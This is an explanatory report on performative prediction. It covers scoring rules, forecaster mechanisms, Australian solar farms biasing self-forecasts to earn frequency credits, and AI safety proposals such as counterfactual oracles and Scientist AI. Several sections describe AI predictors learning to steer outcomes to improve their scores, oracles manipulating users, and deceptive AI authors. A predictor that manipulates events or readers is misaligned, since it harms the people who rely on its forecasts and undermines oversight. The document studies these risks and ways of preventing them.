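A different scoring rule can reduce the exaggeration but cannot remove it in general. To see why, let G(p) be the average score of a forecaster whose forecast p is correct, with higher scores better. For the Brier score, G(p) = −p(1 − p). Under any strictly proper rule, G curves upwards, and when the true chance is q the average score is

G(p) + G′(p)(q − p)

Here G′ is the slope of G and G″, below, is its curvature. If q responds to the forecast with slope b, setting the derivative of this score to zero gives

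p − q = b G′(p) / G″(p)

The left side is the error in the best report. It is zero only if nobody reacts or if G is flat at that forecast, which can happen at no more than one value of p (0.5 for the Brier score). At a report of 0.425 and a slope of −0.5, the formula gives an error of 0.0375, the gap between 0.425 and 0.3875.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule and every fixed point strictly between 0 and 1, there is a response under which a false report scores better. This holds even if the response is weak enough for the fixed point to be unique. They also show that if the response is drawn at random from a broad family of smooth curves, the probability that the best report is an honest one between 0 and 1 is zero.

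They also limit how large the error can be. For a yes-or-no forecast under the Brier score, the reported chance differs from the true one by at most

(steepest response slope) × (distance of the report from 0.5)

so the error can never exceed half the slope. In simulations with straight-line responses, the worst errors reached this limit for slopes up to 0.5. At higher slopes the errors shrank again, because the outcome follows the forecast so closely that even an extreme report comes nearly true.

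Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random linear responses with five possible outcomes and found the best report for 948 of them. The error, measured as the square root of the summed squared errors in the five probabilities, averaged 0.10 and was above 0.138 in a quarter of cases. These figures show that large errors are possible without an unusual response, but not how common such errors are among real forecasters, because the responses were invented.

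For yes-or-no questions, a customer can make the error as small as it likes by choosing a rule whose curvature is large compared with its slope. An exponential rule, with G(p) = e^(Kp), has G′/G″ = 1/K at every forecast, so the error is b/K. In the traffic example, setting K = 50 reduces the error from 3.75 percentage points to 1.

The penalty for a small misstatement then varies enormously with the true chance. With K = 50, it is about 22,000 times as large when the true chance is 0.6 as when it is 0.4, so a forecaster would put nearly all its effort into the first kind of day. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with a similarly tight limit on the error has this defect, and that the defect worsens exponentially as the limit tightens.

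An exponential rule still favours some fixed points over others. With G(p) = e^(Kp), the newspaper would score best near the fixed point where the chance of a run is 90 percent. Replacing p with 1 − p would favour the 10 percent fixed point instead. The rule's designer can therefore choose which fixed point to favour, but has to know which outcome is better.

No such remedy exists for three or more outcomes, such as a road that may be clear, slow or jammed. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under any proper rule, some responses of a given strength lead to errors above a certain limit. For weak responses, this limit is roughly proportional to their strength.

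Chan looked at audits as an alternative. The expert faces an expected penalty that rises with the square of the distance between the report and the fixed point. In the traffic example, a penalty of three times the squared distance would lower the best report from 0.425 to 0.41. No finite penalty of this kind lowers it to 0.40, because the penalty for a very small exaggeration is smaller than the gain.

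Chan proposes paying the expert a fixed fee regardless of accuracy, so that the expert gains nothing by steering the outcome and loses money only by misreporting. This requires an auditor who knows the honest forecast, or who is at least more likely to catch an expert the further the report strays from it. A city with such an auditor might have little need to buy forecasts.

### Paying forecasters to beat each other

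Another approach is to ask the forecaster what would happen under each decision a customer might make. A road authority could ask for the chance of a clear road under plan A and under plan B. If the forecast affects traffic only through the authority's choice of plan, it cannot change the chance under either plan, though it can still influence which plan the authority chooses.

Hudson repeats an example from Othman and Sandholm, adapted here to a road authority and the Brier score. The road has a 50 percent chance of being clear under plan A and a 25 percent chance under plan B. An honest forecaster leads the authority to choose A and has an average loss of 0.25. A forecaster that falsely puts A's chance at 20 percent leads the authority to choose B, the worse plan, but has an average loss of 0.1875 because B's result is easier to predict. Othman and Sandholm proved that if the authority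 always picks the plan that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can rule out this problem with a single forecaster.

Hudson's remedy is to hire at least two forecasters and pay each one according to how far it beats the average of the others. These relative scores always add up to zero. For each plan, the authority believes the most favourable forecast, then chooses the plan that looks best.

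Suppose both forecasters put A at 20 percent and B at 25. The authority chooses B, and both score zero. If one of them told the truth about A instead, the authority would switch to A. The honest forecaster's loss would be 0.25 and the other's 0.34, so the honest one would gain 0.09 and its rival would lose the same amount. Exaggerating B's merits fails too. If one forecaster puts B at 60 percent, the authority chooses B, and an honest rival wins by 0.12. A forecaster no longer gains by making the outcome more predictable, because that lowers both forecasters' losses equally.

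Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the authority chooses the plan it would prefer if it knew the true odds, and all forecasters are honest about that plan. Among rules that treat all outcomes and forecasters alike, only zero-sum ones can achieve this. Forecasts for the rejected plan may still be somewhat wrong. If the authority is willing to choose at random among several acceptable plans, it can get honest forecasts for all of them without having to pick a disastrous plan.

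These proofs assume that every forecaster knows the true odds. Real forecasters have different data, so they may disagree even if all are honest. Hudson shows that one version of the mechanism, in which the authority always picks a plan that the forecasters disagree about, fails after even tiny errors. The version in the example is more robust, since a small error leads at worst to a plan nearly as good as the best one.

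The forecasters must also care only about their scores. Zero-sum payments would not stop a forecaster that owns a toll road from favouring the plan that sends traffic there. A published travel time also reaches thousands of drivers who each make their own decision, so a road authority has no single choice to condition the forecast on.

Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks in an invented world with eight actions and eight outcomes. The training method let each network take account of how its forecasts changed the user's choice. Networks that trained alone became more accurate about whichever action the user chose, but their accuracy across all actions improved early and then fell sharply, and the user's benefit stopped rising. With zero-sum training, both kept improving. Zero-sum training also undid manipulation that a network had already learned. When the competing forecasts differed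 slightly, it did so faster than just removing the incentive to manipulate. The networks either made identical forecasts or were random variations of the same network, so the experiment provides little evidence about rival firms with different information.

### Accurate forecasts that leave a group worse off

Even an honest forecaster can do harm if it doesn't care which of several correct forecasts it gives. *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (Góis, Mofakhami et al., 2025) studies groups that avoid a disaster only if enough members pay to prevent it. Each member sees a public forecast of what the others will do.

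Suppose ten factories share a strained grid. If at least five cut their load, there is no blackout. If fewer do, there is a 40 percent chance of a blackout that costs each factory $100,000. Cutting load costs a factory $20,000. The forecaster names the factories it expects to cut, and after each round it updates the list to those that cut in that round. A factory that trusts the forecast cuts only if exactly four others are on the list, because otherwise its own cut wouldn't change the risk of a blackout.

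| Factories the first forecast names | Factories that cut in round 1 | In round 2 | From round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Any other number | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the forecast names five factories, each of them sees that the grid needs its cut, and the other five see that theirs are unnecessary. The forecast comes true, and the group's total expected cost is $100,000. From almost any other starting point, retraining soon leads to the forecast that nobody will cut. That forecast is also perfectly accurate, but the expected cost is $400,000.

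Góis and colleagues prove that if everyone belongs to the same group and trusts the forecast completely, retraining settles within two steps. If the first forecasts are chosen at random, the probability that nobody cooperates from then on approaches 1 as the group grows.

In simulated networks of 20 members, members lost trust in a forecaster after inaccurate forecasts. A forecaster trained for accuracy led to very little cooperation unless each group needed only about 20 or 30 percent of its members to help. A forecaster trained for the group's welfare achieved more cooperation but made less accurate forecasts. It could not ignore accuracy, because members who stop trusting a forecast stop responding to it. In a network of three members, the best policy for welfare was to let trust decline for a while, then rebuild it with more accurate forecasts.

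The welfare-seeking predictor knew exactly how members make decisions, which no grid operator does. The game is closer to a voluntary appeal to save power, where a forecast that few people will respond can discourage people who would otherwise have responded, than to Ontario or Texas, where a factory saves money by cutting its load whatever others do. Góis and colleagues reject deliberately false forecasts as unethical, but argue that a forecaster who can choose among several accurate forecasts cannot avoid influencing the result.

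### Owners, navigation firms and performative power

Many forecasters earn far more from the outcome than from predicting it correctly. Suppose a company has a battery that can sell 100 MWh this evening, and it also publishes a price forecast that other battery owners follow. When the forecast is low, those owners sell earlier in the day and leave less power for the evening. If the evening price is 250 − 0.25 × forecast, in dollars per MWh, a forecast of $200 would be accurate because it leads to a price of $200. A forecast of $100 would raise the price to $225 and earn the company an extra $2,500. A payment for accuracy would have to exceed $2,500 to keep the company honest, although other owners would probably stop believing its forecasts after a few such evenings.

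In Australia, a power plant's bid also forecasts the plant's behaviour, because AEMO's price forecasts depend on the bids. AER's *Semi-Scheduled Generator Compliance Bulletin* (2025) explains that the market rules forbid misleading bids, meaning bids that the generator does not genuinely intend to honour or has no reasonable basis for making. A generator that changes a bid less than 30 minutes before it applies must also record what happened, when it found out and why it changed the bid. These rules give the regulator evidence of the generator's intentions, which it would not get by checking forecast accuracy.

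A navigation app that shortens its users' trips attracts more users, even if it slows other drivers down. But if the firm judges its app by how closely trips match the forecast, it also has a reason to recommend predictable roads. Suppose one route always takes 25 minutes and another is equally likely to take 15 or 27. An app that sends everyone down the first route makes perfect forecasts, but its users' trips take four minutes longer on average than they would on the second.

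How much such motives matter depends on how far a firm can move people. In *Performative Power* (2022), Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner proposed a measure of this:

performative power = the largest value, over all actions f open to the firm, of the average over users u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here z(u) is what user u does now, z_f(u) is what the same user would do if the firm took action f, and dist measures how different the two are. A firm whose app sends its 200 users down route A might instead show times that favour route B. If dist is 1 for a change of route and 0 otherwise, and 150 users would switch, the firm's power over its users is at least 0.75. Its power over all 1,000 drivers on both routes is at least 0.15. Another action might move more people, so an experiment that tests one change to the app can only show a minimum.

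The measure describes what a firm could do, whether or not it has a reason to. A firm with little power gains little from exaggerating. In the traffic example, weakening the response slope from −0.5 to −0.05 cuts the gain from the best false report to about a fiftieth. Splitting drivers among several independent apps could therefore weaken each firm's incentive to steer them, even if the apps together move just as much traffic.

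### Wind and solar farms that forecast their own output

Since September 2019, Australian wind and solar farms have been able to forecast their own output for dispatch, and some appear to have used this to lower their charges. Every five minutes, AEMO needs to know how much each farm could produce at the end of the next interval. It has its own forecasts, but a farm whose forecasts pass an accuracy test can supply the number itself. In the first quarter of 2025, dispatch used these self-forecasts in 47 percent of intervals for large solar farms, according to WattClarity's *Adoption and use of dispatch self-forecasting for solar units, Q1 2025* (2025). (WattClarity is a news site on the Australian market whose publisher has invested in a forecasting company.)

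The forecast usually sets the farm's target, because farms tend to offer their power at prices below zero and AEMO's computer accepts everything they say they can produce. In pv magazine Australia in 2022, the consultant Jonathon Dyson described how this created an opportunity.

The grid's frequency should stay close to 50 hertz. It falls when customers use more power than generators produce, and rises when they use less. AEMO pays some plants to correct small deviations, and until June 2025 it recovered the cost through a method called "causer pays". Every four seconds, AEMO compared the output of each wind or solar farm with a straight path towards its target. When frequency was low, a farm earned a credit for producing more than this path and a debit for producing less. When frequency was high, the reverse applied. Credits could offset debits over four weeks. According to Dyson, these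 charges took between 2 and 10 percent of energy revenue at some solar farms, and 1 to 3 percent at many wind farms.

A farm that expects to produce 100 MW while frequency is low can therefore gain by forecasting 90 MW. Its target becomes 90 MW, so its ordinary output appears to include 10 MW of help in raising the frequency.

| | Honest forecast | Forecast 10 MW too low | Forecast 10 MW too low, with a cap on output |
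|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast and target | 100 MW | 90 MW | 90 MW |
| Actual output | 100 MW | 100 MW | 90 MW |
| Effect on the farm | No deviation | Credit if frequency is low, debit if it is high | Loses the sale of 10 MW |

In the middle column, the forecast does not change the farm's output, but it changes the target used to judge that output. It also leads AEMO to schedule 10 MW from other plants that it does not need. In the last column, the forecast is self-fulfilling. When power lines are congested or the farm's offer is too expensive, AEMO caps the farm's output at its target, even if that target came from a forecast that was too low.

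Dyson wrote that some forecasting firms seemed to avoid this loss by withdrawing their forecasts for an interval or more once a cap applied, so that AEMO used its own forecast instead. WattClarity's *Games that self-forecasters can play* (2025) points out that a farm's own forecast would be most useful to AEMO during a cap, because the farm's current output no longer shows what it could produce.

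To profit from this, a farm has to predict whether frequency will be high or low. AEMO made that easier by using a substitute for actual frequency, the Frequency Indicator, which followed fairly regular patterns. WattClarity (2025) analysed one day at an unnamed solar farm whose forecasts were consistently about 10 percent below its output from around 8:45 to 9:30 am and again from 1 pm. Most of those intervals earned the farm credit. But the strategy did not always work, because AEMO calculated no credit when the indicator disagreed with the actual frequency for too much of an interval. The two disagreed for almost 40 percent of 2024.

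WattClarity acknowledges that one farm's record cannot prove intent. A faulty model could also forecast too low for hours at a time, although it would be less likely to do so exactly when low forecasts earned credit.

AEMO's accuracy test limited the bias but did not prevent it. AEMO stops using a farm's forecasts if they fall below a minimum standard, but biased forecasts that meet the standard carry no penalty. According to WattClarity, a forecast has to fail over one week, then four weeks and then eight before AEMO rejects it. A firm that has failed the first two tests can withdraw enough forecasts that too few remain for the third.

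In February 2025, the AER told the industry that "a number of" generators had submitted biased forecasts, according to letters quoted in WattClarity's *AER wrote letters to Semi-Scheduled participants (and others)* (2025). It warned that this could endanger the power system, make AEMO's forecasts less reliable and leave other companies and consumers to pay a larger share of the cost of controlling frequency. It told farms that self-forecasts must reflect what they expect to be able to produce and must not serve a commercial purpose. Two months earlier, WattClarity reports, the AER had told an industry forum that self-forecasts generally improve accuracy and that it wanted to keep them.

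The charges changed on 8 June 2025. The new scheme takes money from those who disturb the frequency and pays it to those who help steady it, as Energy-Storage.news' *AEMO launches new Frequency Performance Payments reform for Australia’s NEM* (2025) explains. It also replaced the Frequency Indicator with a measure that tracks actual frequency better and is much harder to predict. This makes biasing a forecast riskier, but a farm that guesses the direction correctly can still gain from it. In its letters, the AER said it expected the incentive to remain.

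From June 2025 to April 2026, solar farms paid 32 percent of the penalties under the new scheme while producing 8.7 percent of the electricity, according to Renew Economy's *Frequency penalties are costing some solar farms millions*. The figures come from Julian de Hoog, who founded a solar forecasting company and attributes the high share mainly to unpredictable sunshine. But three solar farms in the same district of Victoria had different results on 3 November 2025. One paid more than A$2 per MWh, another paid just under A$1 and the third earned more than A$2. De Hoog concludes that forecasting and operating decisions make a large difference. The payments alone cannot show whether deliberate bias has declined, because a farm can pay a penalty for an honest mistake or earn a reward for a biased forecast that happened to help.

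## Advanced AI predictors that act on the world

If some Australian solar farms deliberately biased their forecasts, people chose the bias and software applied it. AI safety researchers ask whether a capable AI predictor could start steering events without anyone intending it to. Such a predictor could differ from a load or traffic model in four ways, but few systems have all four properties, so an evaluator should check each one separately.

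| Condition | Typical load or traffic model | Advanced AI predictor | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can represent its own influence | Its inputs are the weather, the hour and past load | Its training text describes bank runs and market panics | Does its forecast change correctly when it learns that people will read it? |
| Its outputs have many channels of effect | One number per hour or road | Explanations, advice, computer code | What can it output, and who receives it? |
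| Copies advise many users at once | One operator or a few apps | One model may answer millions of people | Do its users' actions move together? |
| Agents carry out its forecasts | People or simple programs react | Software built on the same model buys, books or switches things | Which actions follow without a person's approval? |

Simple systems already meet some of these conditions. A navigation app advises many drivers at once, and a home battery acts on a price forecast without anyone's approval. The second channel is much wider when a predictor answers in text. A peak forecast between 40 and 60 GW, rounded to the nearest 0.1 GW, has 201 possible values, while a ten-word answer drawn from a 1,000-word vocabulary has 10³⁰.

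Shared advice also keeps errors from cancelling out. If 1,000 traders independently misjudge a price by about $10 each, their average is off by about 30 cents. If they all rely on the same model and it is off by about $10, their average is off by about $10 too.

When one system both forecasts and acts, the response slope can approach 1. Suppose an agent controls the charging of 10,000 cars and also tells the grid operator how much power they will draw at 3 am. It can make a forecast of either 20 MW or 60 MW come true, so its accuracy doesn't show whether 3 am was a sensible time to charge. People who act on a forecast can also make it come true. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes models that predict whether a patient will die. A high predicted risk of death can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient's death then makes the prediction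 look right.

A forecast can have wide influence without being accurate. *Price as Focal Point* (Nechepurenko, 2026) argues that odds on a prediction market influence behaviour most when a price move lasts, many kinds of traders take part and other markets agree. After the June 2024 presidential debate, Donald Trump's odds on the Polymarket exchange rose by 11 percentage points, but only 2 points remained four hours later. The odds rose by about as much after the July assassination attempt and stayed up. Nechepurenko expects the second rise to have affected donors and journalists more, but bases this on an index with partly assumed values and did not measure what either group did.

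### The steering argument and the reply

According to the steering argument, a system trained only for accuracy may learn to raise its score by making events easier to predict, if it can work out how its forecasts affect people. Hudson repeats an extreme version of this worry, that such a system could score better if people died, because dead people are much more predictable than living ones.

The usual reply is that ordinary training doesn't reward a model for influencing outcomes. If a model is trained on last year's traffic records, its outputs can't change whether there was a jam on 3 March, so training lowers the loss only by moving the outputs closer to what happened. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) base a whole design on this argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*.

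The reply is right about the training signal, but it leaves open what the system does after release. One predictor might output its estimate of the chance, while another might search possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score. On recorded data, no forecast changes the outcome, so both give identical answers and more such data cannot favour either one. Their answers differ only once drivers respond. In the earlier example, where a warning of a jam keeps drivers away, the first predictor publishes the accurate 40 percent and the second publishes 42.5 percent.

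Hudson lists four routes to steering. This example combines two of them: search over forecasts, and behaviour that appears only when a system trained on historical data can influence events. The third is selection by something other than gradient updates (small parameter changes that reduce a model's loss), such as competition between firms. The fourth is that developers may one day build powerful systems without using gradients.

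### Which training methods reward influence

| Training method | Can influence earn a reward? |
|---|---|
| Fitting recorded data once | No, because the outcomes are fixed |
| Reinforcement learning on questions that have already resolved | No, because nobody can act on the forecasts before the outcome |
| Online learning or repeated retraining on outcomes after publication | Not within an update that treats the outcome as given, but yes if developers keep whichever version had the lowest error after release |
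| Reinforcement learning on open questions, with published forecasts | Yes, if training compares the scores of different published forecasts |

Reinforcement learning makes outputs that earned a high reward more likely. Whether it rewards steering depends on which outputs it compares. Suppose developers train a system on live forecasts of the traffic jam. They could publish 40 percent on some days and 42.5 percent on others, then reinforce the forecast with the lower average loss. Or they could have the system produce both forecasts every day, publish one at random and score both against that day's traffic.

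| Published forecast | Actual chance of a jam | Average loss of 40 percent | Average loss of 42.5 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 percent | 40 percent | 0.2400 | 0.2406 |
| 42.5 percent | 38.75 percent | 0.2375 | 0.2388 |

With the first method, developers compare 0.2400 with 0.2388, so training favours the exaggeration. With the second, they compare the two losses within each row, and the 40 percent forecast has the lower loss in both rows. Publishing 42.5 percent still makes the road more predictable, but this lowers the loss for both forecasts, much as in Hudson's zero-sum competition.

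Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method for training language models, makes the second kind of comparison. It scores several answers to the same question and reinforces those that beat the group's average. But it can distort forecasts in another way. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains agents to forecast an event at several dates before it resolves, points out that a proper scoring rule may no longer encourage honest forecasts when developers use it as a training reward.

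Suppose an event has a 40 percent chance of happening, and the model gives two answers, 30 and 40 percent. Under the Brier score, the 40 percent answer scores better by 0.13 when the event happens and worse by 0.07 when it does not, so it does better on average. Standard GRPO divides these differences by the spread of scores in the group, which makes them all the same size when there are only two answers. The 30 percent answer scores better six times in ten, so training favours it.

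### Hidden incentives in small learners

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that changing the training method can lead a predictor to steer outcomes even when the loss function stays the same. In the paper's first test, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average 0, so the best forecast for each in any one round is 0. But if its forecast for one number exceeds 0.5, the other number stops varying in the next round. A forecast just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the squared error and removes the other number's variance, so making it repeatedly lowers the total error over many rounds if that variance is above 0.25.

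Learners trained by gradient descent alone almost always passed the test by staying near 0. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations often failed the test because learners that happened to exaggerate had lower errors later, so the selection step copied them. Failures were more common when replacement was more frequent.

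The learner in this test had no inputs and only two adjustable numbers, so it could not represent its own influence. Selection can produce steering even in a system without this ability, so an evaluator who finds the ability missing cannot rule out steering.

In a second test, the learner played a game against its own previous move. Defecting earned half a point more immediately but reduced the next round's reward by a full point. The researchers set the learner to value only the current reward, so it should always have defected. Population-based training again produced failures, and so did Q-learning, a simpler method that estimates the reward of each action from experience. Three of five Q-learning runs cooperated 80 to 90 percent of the time. These learners usually repeated their last move, so they tended to cooperate after having cooperated, which made cooperation appear more rewarding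 than it was.

Krueger and colleagues proposed moving learners between copies of the environment, so that the benefit of each learner's influence goes to a different learner. This mostly worked in the two tests, although some small populations still cooperated as much as 20 percent of the time. It did not work well in a simulated news service, where population-based training made recommendations accurate sooner but also changed readers' interests and the mix of readers faster. The researchers built these reactions into the simulation, so the results are little evidence of how strongly real readers respond.

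### Language models as forecasters and agents

Researchers have since used reinforcement learning to train language models to forecast real events. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) tested a model on 1,265 Polymarket questions and converted its forecasts into hypothetical trades. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on more than 2,100 resolved Polymarket questions, with a reward based on the Brier score. The model searched the web for evidence, and filters blocked pages published after each question's cutoff date. On 265 test questions its loss was 0.254, against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, at about 5 percent of the cost. The difference could easily be chance, but a small model that matches a much larger one so cheaply makes it practical to give many people their own forecaster.

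The events these models forecast were already over, so the models could not influence them, and the tests cannot show whether the models would exploit such influence if they had it. Researchers could test this directly by putting a language model in the traffic example, training it by each of the two comparisons above, and checking whether its forecasts move from 40 towards 42.5 percent.

A model can also influence events by advising a laboratory on which experiments to run. If it overrated its own ideas, it would steer the research towards them. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) asked five leading models to propose ideas and predict how much each would change a score. On average, a model rated its own ideas only 0.01 standard deviations higher than other models did (margin of error about 0.07). All five underestimated large changes. This is good evidence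 against a simple preference for their own ideas, but the predictions were not used to choose which experiments to run. A laboratory that runs only the ideas with high forecasts cannot learn whether it was wrong to reject the others.

*Reflexivity as Prompt* (Park, 2026) tested whether telling models about feedback makes them better forecasters. George Soros's theory of reflexivity holds that share prices alter the business conditions they are meant to reflect. For example, a firm with a high share price can raise money more easily. Park gave three models several years of anonymised monthly prices from two boom-and-bust periods and asked whether the next month's price would rise or fall. All the prompts outlined the stages of a boom and bust. The fullest one added company earnings and explained how feedback works at each stage. The table compares this prompt with the simplest one over 144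 months.

| | 36 months of history | 60 months of history |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.9% to 50.7% correct | 52.8% to 59.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.2% to 56.9% | 56.2% to 52.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54.9% to 56.9% | 54.9% to 59.0% |

Park interprets the differences as evidence that each model combines the theory with its own prior view of markets. The differences may also be due to chance, since the largest gain is nine more correct months out of 144. In the prompts, Park explained how investors move prices but did not ask the models to consider the effect of their own forecasts, leaving that for future work.

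Evidence about agents has similar limits. The trades in these studies were hypothetical, so they could not move a price. *Agentic Digital Twins* (Burr, Enzer and colleagues, 2026) cites a simulation in which electric cars that followed similar price rules for charging created peaks that destabilised the grid. As with home batteries, the cause was a shared rule, so the result would apply to AI agents that behave alike, but it does not show that they do. The paper also offers a thought experiment about routing, in which one manufacturer's cars change lanes to avoid a queue, another's brake in response, and the city's buses slow down. This creates a jam with no obstacle, even though each system follows its own certified rules.

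### A routing example that confuses stable with optimal

*Agentic Digital Twins* also contains a toy calculation about a navigation app. A setting θ runs from 0, where the app never reroutes drivers, to 1, where it reroutes them aggressively. Higher settings shorten the average trip but make travel times less predictable. Burr and colleagues combine the two effects into a social cost, which is lowest at about θ = 0.3, and call that point performatively stable.

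By their formulas, 0.3 is the performatively optimal point, because their curve shows the cost of each setting under the traffic that setting creates. To test whether 0.3 is stable, they would have to hold fixed the traffic it creates and check whether another setting has a lower cost. Their cost appears to depend only on travel times, which do not change if the traffic is held fixed. Every setting would then have the same cost and count as stable, so the test would give no reason to prefer 0.3.

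Burr and colleagues conclude that a city could become locked into this setting because data collected under it would keep confirming it. The setting's stability could support that conclusion, but its being at a minimum of the cost curve does not. They use the correct formula for the optimum later, when they describe a system that controls a whole city's traffic.

### Oracles scored only when nobody reads them

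Several proposals try to remove the reward for influence altogether. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, consider an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions, and assume the worst about it: that it is extremely intelligent and would manipulate its users if that raised its reward. Their counterfactual oracle works as follows:

1. The oracle gives an answer, and a random draw decides whether anyone will see it.
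2. Usually people do see it. The system first shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero, then shows them the answer.
3. Occasionally nobody sees it. An automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the answer with a proper scoring rule.

The oracle earns a reward only for answers that nobody reads, so it gains nothing by influencing readers. Its best answer is the outcome it expects if nobody reads that answer. In the first peak-demand example, this is 50 GW, the peak without a forecast. That figure often cannot be determined from ordinary records.

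Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on 26 invented companies. Each company earned a fixed profit if nobody read the forecast, or 70 percent of that profit plus 60 percent of the forecast if people did. A small neural network learned to predict the unread profits almost perfectly, but its error on published forecasts never disappeared. For a company that would earn 6 if the forecast went unread, the network learns to predict 6, and publishing that forecast raises the profit to 7.8. The forecast that would match the profit after publication, called the fixed point, is 10.5.

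It is often good when a warning turns out to be wrong because people acted on it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask an oracle about future risks want its predictions to help prevent the outcomes they describe. But an operator deciding how many power stations to start needs a forecast of peak demand after customers have reacted.

The design also needs a lot of data. If one answer in 100 goes unread, 1,000 scored answers require 100,000 questions, and the grid operator misses the warning on each unread day. Other forecasters can also undo the separation between forecast and outcome. If the operator responds to a missing answer by asking a second oracle, the first oracle's best answer has to account for the effect of the second's. If many copies are in use, all their answers would have to go unread at the same time.

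*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant in which answers go unread only in the oracle's planning model, so users always receive them. This avoids the silent days but also loses the data they would provide, so the oracle would have to use ordinary records to infer what would happen if an answer went unread.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design limits the oracle to a short list of safe answers. An answer chosen from a list of 32 carries 5 bits of information. Two such oracles together can send 1,024 different messages, some of which may be unsafe even if every answer on each list is safe. A short list also doesn't prevent self-fulfilling forecasts, because an oracle that is only allowed to name the share most likely to rise can make a share rise by naming it.

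### Conditional questions

Users can ask a predictor what would happen, or what someone would write, under a stated condition, rather than what will happen. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) discusses using such questions to get plans for reducing the risks from AI. For example, a user might ask for the text of a successful research paper from a world where the problem has been solved. The predictor would not need goals of its own, since it would only be predicting what an author would write.

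The danger is that the predictor may predict what a harmful AI would write. *Conditioning Predictive Models* argues that asking for more raises this risk because it means conditioning on something less likely. Bayes' rule shows why. Suppose one paper in 1,000 comes from a deceptive AI and the rest come from people. If both are equally likely to write an ordinary paper, the chance that an ordinary paper comes from the AI is 0.1 percent. If the user instead asks for a brilliant solution, which a human paper contains with probability 1 in 10,000 and an AI paper with probability 1 in 10, the chance that the AI wrote it rises to about 50 percent. Conditioning a predictor therefore works best for modest requests, and when harmful AI authors are very unlikely to begin with.

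If users instead ask what would happen under each decision they could make, a predictor that maximises its score may misreport one of the outcomes, as in the road authority's choice between two plans.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues first proposed "Scientist AI" in 2025 and published a more formal version in July 2026. It aims to separate prediction from any preference about what happens:

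1. Software labels each training record either as an observation or as a claim that someone made. If a company states that its product is safe, the record is evidence that the company said so, and the predictor has to estimate separately whether it is true.
2. The predictor learns to estimate how likely statements are, given a fixed set of these records. The effects of its released forecasts must not influence its training or the developers' choice between versions.
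3. A separate program decides what to release. It withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the odds of a specified harm too far.

In the design's third step, the program deals with performative prediction by looking for a fixed-point forecast. If there are several, it chooses between them by written rules that people can audit. In the bank example, it could publish 10 percent, the fixed point that makes a run least likely. If there is no fixed point, the program publishes a number with a small remaining error. For the factories that all react at 49 GW, it would forecast just below 49 GW, and the peak would be 50 GW.

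An example from Bengio and colleagues shows why accuracy alone cannot rule out steering. Each round, a marker moves one step left or right along a line. If the published chance of a step to the right is between 25 and 75 percent, it becomes the true chance. A predictor could publish 75 percent whenever the marker is left of position 10 and 25 percent whenever it is to the right. This would move the marker to 10, and every forecast would be correct. Bengio and colleagues define a symmetry condition that rules this out, because a pull towards 10 would require an equal pull towards −10 on the other side. The condition does not rule out steering towards 0, the centre of the symmetry.

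The main safety result is a bound:

chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained predictors with about the same loss, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R and C are both small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, which training does not reward. But nobody can compute either number directly.

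To illustrate the rarity, they imagine a harm that requires 10,000 wrong safety judgements, each with a 1 percent chance. If the errors were independent, the chance of all 10,000 occurring would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The theorem does not assume independence, and real errors may share a cause. If a single blind spot produced all 10,000 errors, the harm would be as likely as that blind spot.

The paper specifies what the labelling software must achieve but gives no finished algorithm. Its guarantee covers a single predictor, not two of the four conditions at the start of this section, which are several interacting predictors and agents that developers might build on a predictor. It also assumes that withholding an answer is the safe choice, but a grid operator that withholds a warning may cause a blackout. Bengio and colleagues say that such cases need separate analysis. Competition could also bring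 back the selection that the training rules forbid, because even if every firm followed the rules, customers could keep whichever firm's forecasts had the lowest error after release. *AI Safety* (2026) treats the predictor as one layer of protection, to be combined with other, partly independent controls.

### What carries over from grids and roads

| Evidence from grids and roads | Carries over to an AI predictor when | Only an analogy when |
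|---|---|---|
| Repeated forecasts oscillate if the response is strong | The system forecasts the same quantity again and again and learns from the results | It forecasts a single event, such as the result of a war |
| Users who share a signal crowd into one hour or road | Its users compete for something limited, such as shares, appointments or cheap power | Its users' choices do not affect one another |
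| Random publication can measure a forecast's effect | Outcomes arrive quickly and a silent day does little harm | The outcome is decades away, or silence is dangerous |
| Firms bias forecasts when it pays | A firm with a stake in the outcome controls the system | The concern is a goal that arose in training and that nobody chose |

The mathematics carries over most directly, because it depends on how outcomes respond to a forecast, not on what kind of system made it. A language model that retailers consult about shortages could cause the same oscillations as a peak forecast. The responses measured in energy and traffic systems do not carry over, because they depend on the setting. Ontario's factories cut their load because a charge rewarded them for it, which is not evidence of how people respond to a chatbot. Even within one field, a response measured in one place may not hold in another.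 *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) raises this problem for a job centre whose model predicts who will stay unemployed. The centre offers training to people at high risk, which changes their chances of finding work, so a model trained on Bavarian records may fail when people in the rest of Germany start to react to it.

Physical constraints on grids and roads also limit the swings that an unstable forecast can cause. Operators see the error within hours and can correct the next forecast. Advice that changes what people believe or which research they fund has no comparable limit, and its effects may take years to appear.
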